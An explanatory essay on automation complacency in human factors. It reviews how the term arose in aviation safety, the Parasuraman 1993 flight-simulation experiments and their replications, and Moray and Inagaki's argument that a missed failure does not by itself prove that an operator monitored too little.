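# Complacency or Optimal Monitoring? Why Operators Miss Rare Failures

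## What is the disagreement about?

Automation complacency is a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Psychologists and accident investigators apply it to people who supervise an automated system but give it too little attention, and so fail to notice when it goes wrong. Airline pilots, air traffic controllers and chemical plant operators all supervise automated systems. Nobody in the field doubts that they miss failures, especially rare ones. But in 2000 the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki questioned whether these misses are evidence that operators give the system too little attention, and researchers have argued about it since.

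Suppose a volunteer has three tasks in a desktop flight simulation. She uses a joystick to keep a drifting marker on a target, and she switches pumps on and off to hold the fuel tanks at the right level. Her third task is to monitor a row of engine gauges. When a pointer strays out of range, an automatic system detects the fault and resets it. The experimenter has warned her that the automation is imperfect and that she must press a key if it misses a fault. For twenty minutes it misses nothing. Then a pointer strays, the automation does nothing, and the pointer returns to normal ten seconds later. She was busy with the marker and the pumps and did not press the key. The details are invented, but most experiments on complacency have used a task of this form, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB).

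On one interpretation, she was complacent. Twenty minutes of faultless automation led her to trust it, so she checked the gauges less often than she should have and missed the fault. On the other interpretation, she may have done nothing wrong. She had not had to respond to the gauges for twenty minutes, while the marker and the pumps required constant attention. An ideal monitor who knew how rarely the automation fails, and how much performance suffers with each look away from the joystick, would also have checked the gauges only occasionally and missed a fault that came and went between checks.

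The disagreement is about how often the operator should have checked the gauges. Both sides accept that she missed the fault, and they may also agree that she checked less and less as the minutes went by. But neither the missed fault nor a count of her checks can show whether she checked often enough until someone has worked out the right number.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call her role at the gauges supervisory control. A computer runs the process from moment to moment, and a person sets its targets, watches what it does and takes over when it fails. She still controls the joystick and the pumps manually. Real jobs also often combine supervision with other tasks. For example, a pilot who has engaged the autopilot still has to talk to air traffic control and plan the descent.

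*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a well-known explanation of how people come to have such jobs. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and must also watch the automatic system and call for help or take over when it goes wrong.

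Bainbridge expected people to do this watching badly. Laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth's around 1950, had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge inferred that an automatic alarm must do the basic watching. But somebody must then notice when the alarm has failed, and an operator will not monitor the alarm well either if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring the operator to keep a written log is a traditional but weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

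A deeper difficulty is that even an attentive operator may be unable to tell whether the automation is working properly. A company installs the automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge, at some higher level, whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

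The vigilance studies bear on the volunteer's case less directly than they might seem to, because their participants had one dull thing to watch, while the volunteer has too much to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It occurred in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. The argument about complacency is therefore mostly about how a busy person divides attention among tasks, which is a somewhat different problem from staying alert through a long, uneventful watch.

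### Where the word came from

Researchers took the word "complacency" from aviation safety, where it was used as a warning. A paper by McDonald and Barnhart in the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) has a title that begins "Complacency - It Kills". Psychologists later took their definition from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers and others sent in accounts of hazards they had seen or caused, and analysts removed the names, then summarised and classified each report.

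According to MITRE's research review *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as "self-satisfaction" which may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Parasuraman and Manzey credit the wording to the system's first quarterly report, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, but the word complacency appears nowhere in that report. The definition may well come from the categories the analysts used for coding. After 1,464 reports in three months, Billings and colleagues were already warning that increasing automation, in the air and on the ground, had brought human-factors problems, and that people might not fully understand these problems' potential for serious trouble.

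The definition is an odd mix of a state of mind, self-satisfaction, and a behavior, non-vigilance, which it treats as only a possible consequence. Most of the later dispute is about the word "unjustified". If an automatic system has handled every fault for months, the assumption that it will handle the next one is in some sense well justified, and someone who acts on it and is unlucky does not obviously fit the definition. To apply the definition, an analyst needs a standard for how much confidence the automation's record supports, and the definition does not provide one.

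NASA's researchers could have classified such events differently. A year earlier, a working group that also included Billings and Lauber had published a scheme with no category for complacency, in *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations* (Barnhart, Billings and colleagues, 1975). An analyst using it recorded what kind of behaviour had gone wrong, such as monitoring an aircraft subsystem, and separately listed the conditions at the time, such as misleading instruments, fatigue, boredom or overload. The analyst would record the volunteer's miss as a monitoring error under high workload. The entry would not include how she felt about the automation, which nobody asked her.

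In 1981 Earl Wiener, a leading researcher on cockpit automation, asked in the title of a seminar paper whether complacency was a useful term for air safety. Later writers quote a passage from the paper that describes complacency by its causes and symptoms. According to the passage, which Innes-Jones reproduces in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (2012), experience, training and knowledge ought to prevent accidents but contribute to complacency, and complacent crews then hurry through checklists, watch their instruments less closely and take shortcuts. The consultancy Aerossurance calls this definition paradoxical on its page *Complacency*. Innes-Jones makes the more damaging complaint that the passage never identifies a single behaviour an investigator could look for.

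Later authors did not agree on what complacency means. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, lists terms that the literature has equated with it, including overconfidence, contentment, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). Critics object that each of these replaces one broad term with another. An investigator who calls a controller "overconfident" instead of "complacent" has still not said what the controller did, or what in the controller's mind led to it.

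In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a working definition of complacency meant to improve on earlier ones. It has three parts: a human operator is monitoring an automated system; the operator monitors it less often than some standard or optimum; and the shortfall has an observable effect on the performance of the whole system, typically a malfunction that the operator fails to notice. The definition drops self-satisfaction and keeps only what a researcher could in principle measure. But its scope is narrow, as Innes-Jones points out. It applies only where someone is monitoring automation, the optimum is known, and researchers can connect the monitoring to the performance. A builder who leaves off a hard hat may be complacent in the everyday sense, but research on this definition barely applies to him.

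### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical monitoring

Moray went further and defined complacency by the looking alone. Researchers on monitoring call each look at a source of information a sample, and the number of looks per unit of time the sampling rate. A normative model is a calculation of the rate at which an ideal monitor would sample, given how often the source goes wrong, what a look costs and what a miss costs. In Moray's strict sense a person who samples less often than this optimum is complacent. One who samples at the optimum is eutactic, from the Greek for "well ordered", or in plainer words well calibrated, and one who samples more often is sceptical. (Some papers print "eutectic", a term from metallurgy for the mixture with the lowest melting point. They mean eutactic.)

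Suppose the volunteer should ideally check her gauges every twenty seconds. If she does, she is eutactic; if she checks once a minute she is complacent, and if she checks every five seconds she is sceptical. The sceptical monitor will catch every gauge fault that lasts ten seconds, and an experimenter who scored only the gauges would rank her the best of the three. But she looks away from the marker twelve times a minute instead of three, so she tracks it less well. The eutactic monitor, if she spaces her looks evenly, will miss about half of the ten-second faults even though she is dividing her attention as well as anyone could.

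This vocabulary, unlike everyday speech, allows that a person can look too much. It also changes what a critic of the operator has to prove. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 definition and Moray's both require a standard, but only the 2010 definition depends on luck. If an operator hardly glances at the gauges for an hour and the automation never fails, she is complacent by Moray's definition. By the 2010 definition she is not yet complacent, because her neglect has had no visible effect.

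Whether an operator was complacent then depends on the optimal monitoring rate, which is hard to determine. SKYbrary's entry reports the critics' view that a rigorous optimal rate for supervisory monitoring is very difficult to define, and treats under-sampling as impossible to establish for that reason. If that is right, an investigator cannot show that a controller looked too seldom, nor can the controller's defenders show that the rate was right. An optimal rate is probably easier to define in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the failure rate and can attach a penalty to every look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one such calculation for a flight simulation in which one task is automated.

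### An attitude, a behaviour and an outcome

Researchers have used "complacency" for an attitude (trust in the automation, or self-satisfaction), a behaviour (how often the person looks) and an outcome (the failure that the person missed). Experimenters measure the attitude with questionnaires, the behaviour with eye trackers or records of which displays a person opened, and the outcome with the detection rate, which is the share of automation failures that the person notices in time. The three often go together, because trust in a reliable system can lead people to look at it less, and people who look less will on the whole miss more. But a person can trust the automation and still check it often, or check it rarely and still notice a failure, so none of the three is a sure sign of the others.

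A pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may still read the instruments on schedule because the airline's procedures require it, while the volunteer may distrust the automation but hardly look at it because the joystick leaves her no time. Even when trust does reduce monitoring, the operator need not be self-satisfied. Innes-Jones describes the reduction as a calculated decision, in which the operator weighs the benefit of a lower workload against the risk of an automation failure. A questionnaire about trust will not show whether the operator weighed these well.

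Looking also does not reliably lead to noticing. In 1976, Billings and colleagues described a five-minute failure of radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre. The warning that should have told controllers their display had frozen also failed, so their screens still looked normal. A controller could have looked every second and seen nothing wrong. In less extreme cases, as SKYbrary's entry notes, detection depends on how far the signal stands out from the background and how much evidence the person wants before acting, both of which are separate from how often the person looks.

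Moray and Inagaki objected most to inferring the behaviour from the outcome, and Barnhart and colleagues had warned against a similar inference in 1975. They described a private pilot who flew home non-stop from Wisconsin to Ohio, ran out of fuel five miles short of the airfield and landed in a farm field with the wheels up. They argued that an outcome is not "obvious" evidence of an error, so the landing alone did not show that he had failed to choose the safest option. Severe weather was approaching when he took off, so leaving promptly may have been the right decision given what he knew. An investigator might also find that the forecast winds were wrong, or that the fuel gauges read high as the tanks ran low.

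## What did the experiments that first reported complacency find?

Most later work on complacency starts from two experiments at the Catholic University of America, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) described in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people took part, each in four half-hour sessions of simulated flight. In one experiment, they tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between higher and lower reliability every ten minutes detected 82%. In the other experiment, the gauges were the only task, and participants detected nearly every failure with either kind of automation.

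People who monitored only the gauges scored nearly perfectly, so the faults were not too hard to see. Their score also limits how far trust can explain the misses, because they used the same automation, with the same record, and showed no visible neglect.

### Inside the 1993 experiment

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report for the US Navy, describes the constant-versus-variable experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults supervised four meters showing temperatures and pressures. Normally each pointer wandered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one pointer began to wander around a point off centre instead. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the automation missed it, the green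 "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. Participants could detect these missed faults only by reading the pointers, and because the pointers never stood still, a single glance may not always have been enough.

Reliability was the share of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block that the automation caught. For half of the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 (87.5%) in every block and left 2 for the person. For the other half, it caught 9 (56.25%) and left 7. For the variable group, it switched between these two levels from block to block. Some later reviews give the lower level as 52%, but that is impossible with 16 malfunctions, since catching 8 would be 50% and catching 9 would be 56.25%.

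The experimenters told participants that the computer would now take care of the gauges, so they should focus on the tracking and the fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it and respond to anything it missed. A participant who took the first instruction seriously had good reason to spend little time looking at the gauges.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. The variable group did better in every later block, and after the fourth block it was detecting more than 80% of the failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In the 1993 paper, the groups separate later, at about twenty minutes. For the last twenty minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to handle all sixteen malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant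 group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

Parasuraman and colleagues thought the constant group had not put its attention to better use elsewhere. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management, they responded equally fast when they did respond, and they had detected malfunctions equally well when everyone monitored the gauges manually. This is the experiment's best evidence that people looked at the gauges too little, rather than just missing failures. The variable group caught four failures in five and still tracked as well as anyone, so it seems the constant group could have checked the gauges more often without tracking worse.

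But equal scores in two small groups are weak evidence that looking at the gauges more often didn't hurt performance on the other tasks. In another experiment in the same Navy report, participants tracked significantly better when the computer took over one of their other tasks, so attending to the gauges or the pumps does make tracking worse. Fuel scores in that experiment varied so much from person to person that an apparent benefit of automation did not reach statistical significance. Similar variation could have hidden a modest drop in performance from watching the gauges.

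More strangely, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes detected about the same share of those malfunctions as people whose automation missed two. The experimenters welcomed this because people generally detect frequent signals more easily than rare ones, and they wanted to show that the variable group had not done better just because it had more failures to find. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants sensibly adjusted how often they looked to suit the failure rate, since an ideal monitor would surely look more often at gauges that needed attention three and a half times as often.

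There were probably only about six people at each constant level of reliability, though. If individual averages had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of six would be 25 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 14 points. A gap of 30 points would then not have been statistically significant. When May, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a range of reliabilities in 1993, people detected more failures as the automation became less reliable, but even with the least reliable automation they detected fewer than people who monitored by hand.

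### How well the result has held up

Indramani Singh, one of the original experimenters, later repeated the comparison at Banaras Hindu University with a larger sample. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, tested 80 non-pilots for an hour each. The group whose automation was constantly 87.5% reliable detected 41% of the failures, and the group whose automation alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability detected 59%. As in 1993, the constant-reliability group detected fewer failures, but the gap was 18 percentage points instead of 49.

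The replication also lacked a control that the original had, a group with constantly poor automation. The replication's constant group had only the more reliable automation, which failed twice per block, while the variable group's automation failed four and a half times on average. So the variable group may have done better because its automation varied, or because more frequent failures gave people more reason to check. The 1993 design could in principle separate these explanations. But if the results from its constantly poor group are as uncertain as the small numbers suggest, the evidence that variability itself helps is weaker than textbooks tend to imply.

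Individuals differed widely. In the 2007 replication, the constant group had a mean detection rate of 41%, with a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the scoring, since a participant with two failures to detect in a block could only score 0, 50 or 100%. But the spread is too large for the average to represent a typical operator. Anyone who argues that reliable automation makes people complacent also has to explain why it affects some people so much more than others.

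Researchers also examined whether personality could explain the missed failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, gave 24 non-pilots the flight tasks, a test of introversion and the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to automation. MITRE summarises a related study in which 40 undergraduates completed two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Students who scored high on the complacency scale monitored the automated system worse than low scorers. They also did worse at the tracking task, which counts against the idea that they had neglected the gauges to concentrate on tracking.

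It is less clear that the questionnaire picks out complacent people. In the same study, its scores correlated at 0.60 with a measure of how easily people get bored, and at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention and memory. Someone who forgets appointments and gets bored easily may do badly at both tasks for reasons that have little to do with the automation.

### The experiment that found no complacency

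Four years before the 1993 paper, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) at the Federal Aviation Administration's Civil Aeromedical Institute in Oklahoma City had looked for the same effect and mostly failed to find it. For *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, they sat 40 students in front of a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed sixteen aircraft moving along two flight paths, and a small block of text beside each aircraft gave its altitude. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, because the students had to compare the numbers repeatedly.

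Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to these pairs. The experimenters programmed it to miss two of the 24 pairs, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end, so it was about 92% reliable. The twenty students with the aid had 40 chances in total to catch a pair it missed, and they caught 35 (87.5%). The twenty students without the aid caught the same two pairs 36 times out of 40 (90%).

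At the aid's first failure, however, the aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the conflict, against 14.1 seconds for students who had never had an aid, a statistically significant difference. Their slower responses still counted as detections because each conflict stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, whereas a malfunction in the flight simulation lasts only ten. With a window of twenty seconds, Thackray and Touchstone might well have reported an effect of the aid on misses too.

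By the second failure the gap had almost closed, to 26.0 seconds against 23.9. The experimenters had expected it to widen as dependence on the aid grew over the two hours. The aided students had hardly changed, but the unaided ones had slowed down, presumably because they were tired after two hours of comparing altitudes. An aid that slows people at first but spares them some fatigue might leave them no worse off in the end, although two failures per person are too few to settle that.

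These students did much better than the ones in Washington. Thackray and Touchstone attributed this to the instructions. They had told the aided students that an important part of the task was to act as a backup and catch what the computer missed, and students in their laboratory tended to take the role of controller seriously. Parasuraman and his colleagues had told their participants to concentrate on something else. The radar students also had no joystick task or fuel tanks to look at. Because the two studies differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed, but the 1993 experiment with gauges alone suggests that removing the other tasks would be enough.

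Thackray and Touchstone left open the possibility that complacency existed. They warned that real control systems would fail far less often than the aid in their experiment did, and that a convincing answer might need long field studies with failures introduced on purpose.

### When the automation fails only once

The concern about realism applies even more to the 1993 experiment. Its automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, and no airline would fly a system that unreliable. An operator at work might see one failure in a year. If people monitor badly when failures are fairly common, they might do even worse when failures are rare, but that needs testing.

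Molloy and Parasuraman tested a rare failure in 1996 by letting the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People doing all three flight tasks with automated engine monitoring were worse at noticing the failure than people who did the same tasks but monitored the engines by hand. More of the people with automation noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. The same decline appeared in a group who did only a simple vigilance task, but not in people who monitored only the engine gauges. Both competing tasks and time therefore seem to matter, and complacency in a busy operator may be harder to separate from an ordinary decline in vigilance than the 1993 results suggest.

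Nathan Bailey extended the test over several sessions in a dissertation at Old Dominion University, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), which became the basis of a journal article by Bailey and Scerbo (2007). Participants performed a manual flying task while they monitored simulated aircraft displays, and in one of the two studies they had only one automation failure to detect over three sessions. Bailey reported that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as participants gained experience. Bailey also reported that the difficulty of checking a display was among the most important influences, with monitoring declining most on the harder displays.

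Bailey also found that trust rose with the system's reliability, and that people who reported more trust monitored worse. The traditional account of complacency predicts both findings, but they would also occur if people noticed how reliable the system was and adjusted their checking to match, as a eutactic monitor would.

When each participant sees only one failure, each supplies one hit or one miss, so the researcher learns about groups rather than individuals. De Waard and colleagues faced the same limit in 1999, when they put drivers in a simulated car that controlled its own steering and speed on an automated highway. In an emergency the automation failed to keep a safe distance, and only about half of the drivers took over. The other half could include both drivers who weren't watching the road and drivers who saw the danger but waited for the car to brake, and only those who weren't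 watching were monitoring badly.

### Practice, experience and the position of the display

Extra training did little to reduce complacency. Singh and colleagues gave half of their 80 participants thirty minutes of training with the automation and the other half sixty. The longer training made people respond faster and manage fuel better, but it hardly changed how many failures they caught (51% against 49%). An earlier study in Varanasi had also found no benefit from extra manual training. In a further experiment, Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared thirty and sixty minutes of training among 120 non-pilots under three reliability conditions. Participants again missed the most failures when reliability was high and constant.

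The extra training lasted only half an hour and consisted mostly of practice with automation that usually worked. This practice gave people more evidence that the gauges rarely need attention, so it would be more surprising if it had made them check the gauges more.

Nearly all these participants were students or other people who had never flown an aircraft. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found the effect in experts too, but they may still be less prone to it than students. A pilot's skill in scanning a familiar cockpit may also transfer poorly to watching four meters on a desktop computer.

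The screen layout might also have caused people to miss failures. In the early experiments, the gauges were always off to one side and the manual tasks were in the middle, so people may have been looking elsewhere when the failures occurred. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated task to the centre, but monitoring did not improve. The move made the gauges easier to look at without giving operators any more reason to check them.

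Handing the task back to the operator for a while has worked better. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, compared handing it back at a time set in advance by a model with handing it back when the operator's performance showed it was time. Both methods improved people's monitoring of the automation.

### Why would steady automation be worse?

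Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted the advantage of variable reliability, drawing on an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She used the phrase "premature cognitive commitment" for an attitude that a person forms on first meeting a device and then reinforces each time the device behaves in the same way. Langer thought that routine, repetition and extremes of workload all encourage it, and all of these can occur in an automated cockpit. On this account, operators form a lasting opinion of the automation early if it behaves the same in every block, but have to keep an open mind if its behavior keeps changing.

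This explains why the groups started out alike and then diverged. It also fits the last twenty minutes of the 1993 experiment, when the constant group failed to recover fully after the automation had stopped working. It is harder to reconcile with the results from people whose automation caught only nine of sixteen malfunctions. They had steady evidence that the automation was bad. If they formed a fixed belief in the first ten minutes, they should have concluded, correctly, that the gauges needed constant watching, and they should have detected more failures than people with good automation.

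The experimenters inferred the early commitment from the pattern of misses it was supposed to explain, and did not ask the participants what they believed.

Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, proposed that operators learn not to respond, an explanation that doesn't depend on what operators believe. A connectionist model is a computer simulation in which simple units pass signals to one another through connections whose strength changes with experience. When operators run a task by hand, they press a key if a pointer goes out of range. Once the automation takes over, they usually do nothing when they see the same pointer, because the computer deals with it. Each such occasion weakens the link between seeing the fault and reacting to it, so when the automation finally fails, operators respond slowly or not at all.

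When automation performs poorly or the operator takes manual control for a while, the operator can practise the response again. This would explain why operators monitor better when the automation's reliability varies, and why handing the task back to them helps. Farrell and Lewandowsky showed that their model reproduced both findings, along with the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of having several tasks, using a single learning process. Langer's idea offers little explanation of why the number of tasks should matter so much, beyond including extremes of workload as a cause.

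However, the modellers knew all four findings before they built the model, so reproducing them is a weaker test than predicting something new. An operator who has learned not to respond, unlike one who has stopped looking, may look at the gauge and still fail to press the key. If that is how people miss failures, advice to look more often would not help them much.

### Hits and misses, but no record of looking

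All of these experimenters scored what participants detected, and some also scored how fast. None of the results above comes from a record of where people looked, and researchers repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker only later. The writers still infer attention from detection. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction, so every miss counts as complacency. Singh and colleagues attribute the better detection in their variable group to its members giving the automated task more attention, but they did not measure attention.

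The detection rates alone don't show whether the constant group looked less often than the variable group, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose participants space their looks evenly and always recognise a fault when they look at one. Each fault lasts ten seconds, so someone who looks every thirty seconds will catch a third of them, and someone who looks every twelve seconds will catch about 83%. Those rates are close to the two scores from 1993, so the constant group may have looked less than half as often as the variable group. But the constant group would also score 33% if everyone looked every twelve seconds and people in that group recognised only 40% of the faults they looked at.

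Looking may not have been the only factor. In the 2007 replication, the variable group also pressed the key more often when nothing was wrong, so its members may have needed less evidence before they acted.

Thackray and Touchstone came closest to measuring looks, though indirectly. Occasionally, an aircraft's altitude on the screen changed to three Xs, which were easy to see but which the computer aid did not help students detect. They used the time students took to notice the Xs to gauge how actively they scanned the screen. This time did not differ between the aided and unaided groups, and nobody missed any Xs. Yet the aided students took twice as long to notice the first conflict that the aid had missed. They may have scanned the screen as much as the others, and read the Xs, while leaving the comparison of altitudes to the computer.

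## Why did Moray say that missed failures do not prove complacency?

The 1993 experimenters counted the failures that people missed and concluded that steady automation had made them complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to that inference in "Attention and complacency" (2000), and Moray returned to it in "Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour" (2003). Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson summarise the objection in the proceedings *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004). Complacency is about attention, and even a person who checks the system optimally can miss signals. Proving complacency therefore requires evidence that the person checked less often than was optimal, which a missed signal alone doesn't provide.

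Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's attention is limited, and the eyes can read only one display properly at a time.
2. An operator usually has several displays to watch, so a look at one of them is time taken from the others.
3. A source that rarely goes wrong deserves few looks, because most looks at it find nothing.
4. Even an operator who divides looks as well as possible will therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure comes and goes.
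5. So a missed failure does not show that the operator looked less often than was optimal.

Moray and Inagaki could accept that operators sometimes look too seldom, and Moray would hardly have needed a term for complacent monitoring if nobody ever did it. They also objected to the word "complacency" on moral grounds. In a passage that the consultancy Aerossurance quotes, they complain that it blames operators for what may be "the fault of poor systems design". Their logical point does not depend on this objection, because someone who blames operators still has to show that they looked too seldom.

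### Measuring looks separately from misses

The argument implies that to test for complacency, a researcher has to record directly how often the operator looked and compare that with how often an ideal monitor would have looked. Inferring how often she looked from the failures she missed would be circular, because the misses would be both the evidence that she looked too seldom and the result that looking too seldom is supposed to explain.

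The 1993 experiment could not pass this test because it had neither a proper record of where participants looked nor an optimum to compare it with. The experimenters did watch video of the participants. According to Bagheri and Jamieson, this informal observation revealed no systematic difference in scanning between participants with constant automation and those with variable automation, although the experimenters did not rule out a small one.

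That result counts against the view that the constant group had stopped looking. If differences in looking alone produced the two detection rates, the variable group would have checked the gauges about two and a half times as often. We might expect someone watching the video to notice a difference that large, though it is hard to tell from ordinary video which part of a small screen a person is looking at. If the groups did scan alike, something other than sampling caused the extra misses, and Moray's definition gives no reason to call only one group complacent.

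The missing optimum is a harder problem because better cameras would not have solved it. The experimenters did not tell participants how much tracking error counted as equal to one missed gauge fault. Without that information, many ways of dividing attention are defensible. An experimenter could provide it with a points system, for example by deducting ten points for each missed fault and one for each second the marker is off target. When Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker, they treated the three tasks as equally important. This narrows the choice but still does not specify how many seconds off target equal one missed fault. They acknowledged that more general conclusions would require a comparison with an optimal sampling rate.

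Any calculation of optimal monitoring must assume something about what the monitor knows. In the replication, nobody told participants when they had missed a failure. The more reliable automation corrected 42 of every 48 malfunctions in half an hour and left six for the person. A participant who caught a third of those would see only two failures, and would reasonably judge the automation to be about 95% reliable (42 out of 44) when it was really 87.5% reliable. If she then checked it exactly as often as is optimal for a 95% reliable system, she would be eutactic given the evidence she had, even though she might be complacent by the experimenter's figures. The error could also reinforce itself, because if she checked less she would see fewer failures and think the automation even more reliable.

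It seems fairer to use the failure rate that an operator could have known when judging her, but an engineer needs the true rate to predict how many failures operators will miss.

### When the argument is weaker

The premise that a source that rarely fails needs few checks is plausible only if its failures do about as much damage as those of other sources. If nobody is watching, a failure that is a thousand times rarer but does a thousand times more damage causes the same average loss, so rarity alone is a poor reason to check a source less often. This is why pilots watch for some very unlikely events.

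Bagheri and Jamieson's own calculation raises a more direct difficulty. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and found that the optimal sampling strategy should be the same however reliable the automation is. Such a result could follow from assuming that the monitor must miss nothing. A fault that stays on the screen for ten seconds then requires a look at least every ten seconds, whether faults come twice an hour or twice a minute. But a monitor who followed that rule would catch every fault she could recognise, so missing one would be a sign of under-sampling. Moray's conclusion holds only if the optimal strategy allows some misses in exchange for better performance elsewhere. This is reasonable where looking takes a lot of attention from other tasks and misses do little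 harm, but a critic could reject that assumption for a nuclear plant while accepting it for a desktop simulation.

Whether an operator misses a failure also depends on how long it stays visible. If a fault lasts *d* seconds and the operator looks every *T* seconds, the chance that it falls between two looks is 1 − *d*/*T* when *d* is shorter than *T*, and zero otherwise. A conflict that stays on a radar screen for 90 seconds, as in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, gives an operator who looks every 20 seconds at least four chances to see it. If she misses it, she either looked much less often than that or looked and did not recognise it. Moray's defence of operators therefore applies best to brief failures. For long-lasting failures, it is more useful to ask how late the operator noticed.

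The argument also works best when failures come without warning, as they do in the MATB. In real plants they often build up gradually. Moray himself pointed this out in a keynote address for the 2004 conference, which is also in Vincenzi's proceedings. He described Iosif's work, based on nearly 700 hours of observation of skilled operators in Romania, at manually controlled power stations, at refineries and in simulators. The operators understood well how disturbances develop and used their instruments partly to confirm what they expected. They tended to be looking in the right place when a disturbance came, even if it was rare.

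An operator like that does not check at random times, so a miss would be less likely than the simple formula implies. But Iosif's operators learned how their plants behaved by running them. A supervisor who has mostly watched a computer run the plant may be less able to anticipate its behaviour, and that would be a failure of training or design at least as much as of attention.

### How much does a miss prove?

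A miss can still be evidence that the operator looked too seldom, even though, as Moray argued, it does not prove it.

Suppose an investigator thinks that the volunteer checked her gauges either every twenty seconds, which was optimal, or only once a minute. She missed a fault that lasted ten seconds. The chance of missing it was 1/2 at the optimal rate and 5/6 at the slower rate, so the miss is about 1.7 times as likely if she was complacent. If the investigator first thought the two rates equally likely, the probability of complacency should now be 62.5%, which is weak grounds for an accusation.

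Suppose an experimenter gave her twenty such faults and she caught only three. That score is about 220 times as likely if she looked once a minute as if she looked once every twenty seconds. A detection rate over many trials can therefore be strong evidence against an operator, while a single accident can't. So Moray's objection is a bigger problem for accident investigators, who usually have a single miss to explain, than for psychologists with hundreds of trials.

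The figure of 220 assumes that the volunteer recognises every fault she looks at and that the experimenter already knows that twenty seconds is the optimum. If the first assumption is wrong, frequent looks with poor recognition could produce the same score as rare looks with perfect recognition, as with the 1993 detection rates. More trials, however many, would not distinguish these cases if the experimenter recorded only hits and misses.

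### The reply from Parasuraman and Manzey

Raja Parasuraman, who had led the 1993 experiment, answered Moray in the 2010 review he wrote with Dietrich Manzey. They agreed with him that researchers should measure how people look separately from what they miss, and that an operator who favours the manual tasks may be acting rationally. But they doubted that anyone could apply Moray's standard outside the laboratory, because that would require computing the optimal rate there.

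Their own definition of complacency therefore requires less, because its standard does not have to be calculated. The standard might come from an airline's procedures or from a comparison with people who do the same task without automation.

Such standards are much easier to find, but they change what it means to call someone complacent. A pilot who reads the instruments less often than the manual requires has broken a rule, but whether she also divided her attention badly depends on whether the rule was a good one. Comparison with people working by hand is a worse standard, because in the 1993 experiment they had eight times as many malfunctions to deal with as people with the more reliable automation. It would be sensible for people with the automation to look at the gauges less, so the comparison cannot show whether they looked too little.

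Moray's keynote supports Parasuraman and Manzey's doubt more than one might expect, though he also cited encouraging field and laboratory studies of process operators by Crossman, Cooke and Beishon from 1974. They could predict an operator's minimum sampling rate from what they called the effective bandwidth, the highest frequency at which random disturbances are large enough to push a variable outside its permitted range. An engineer can therefore calculate an approximate minimum sampling rate for a slow industrial process.

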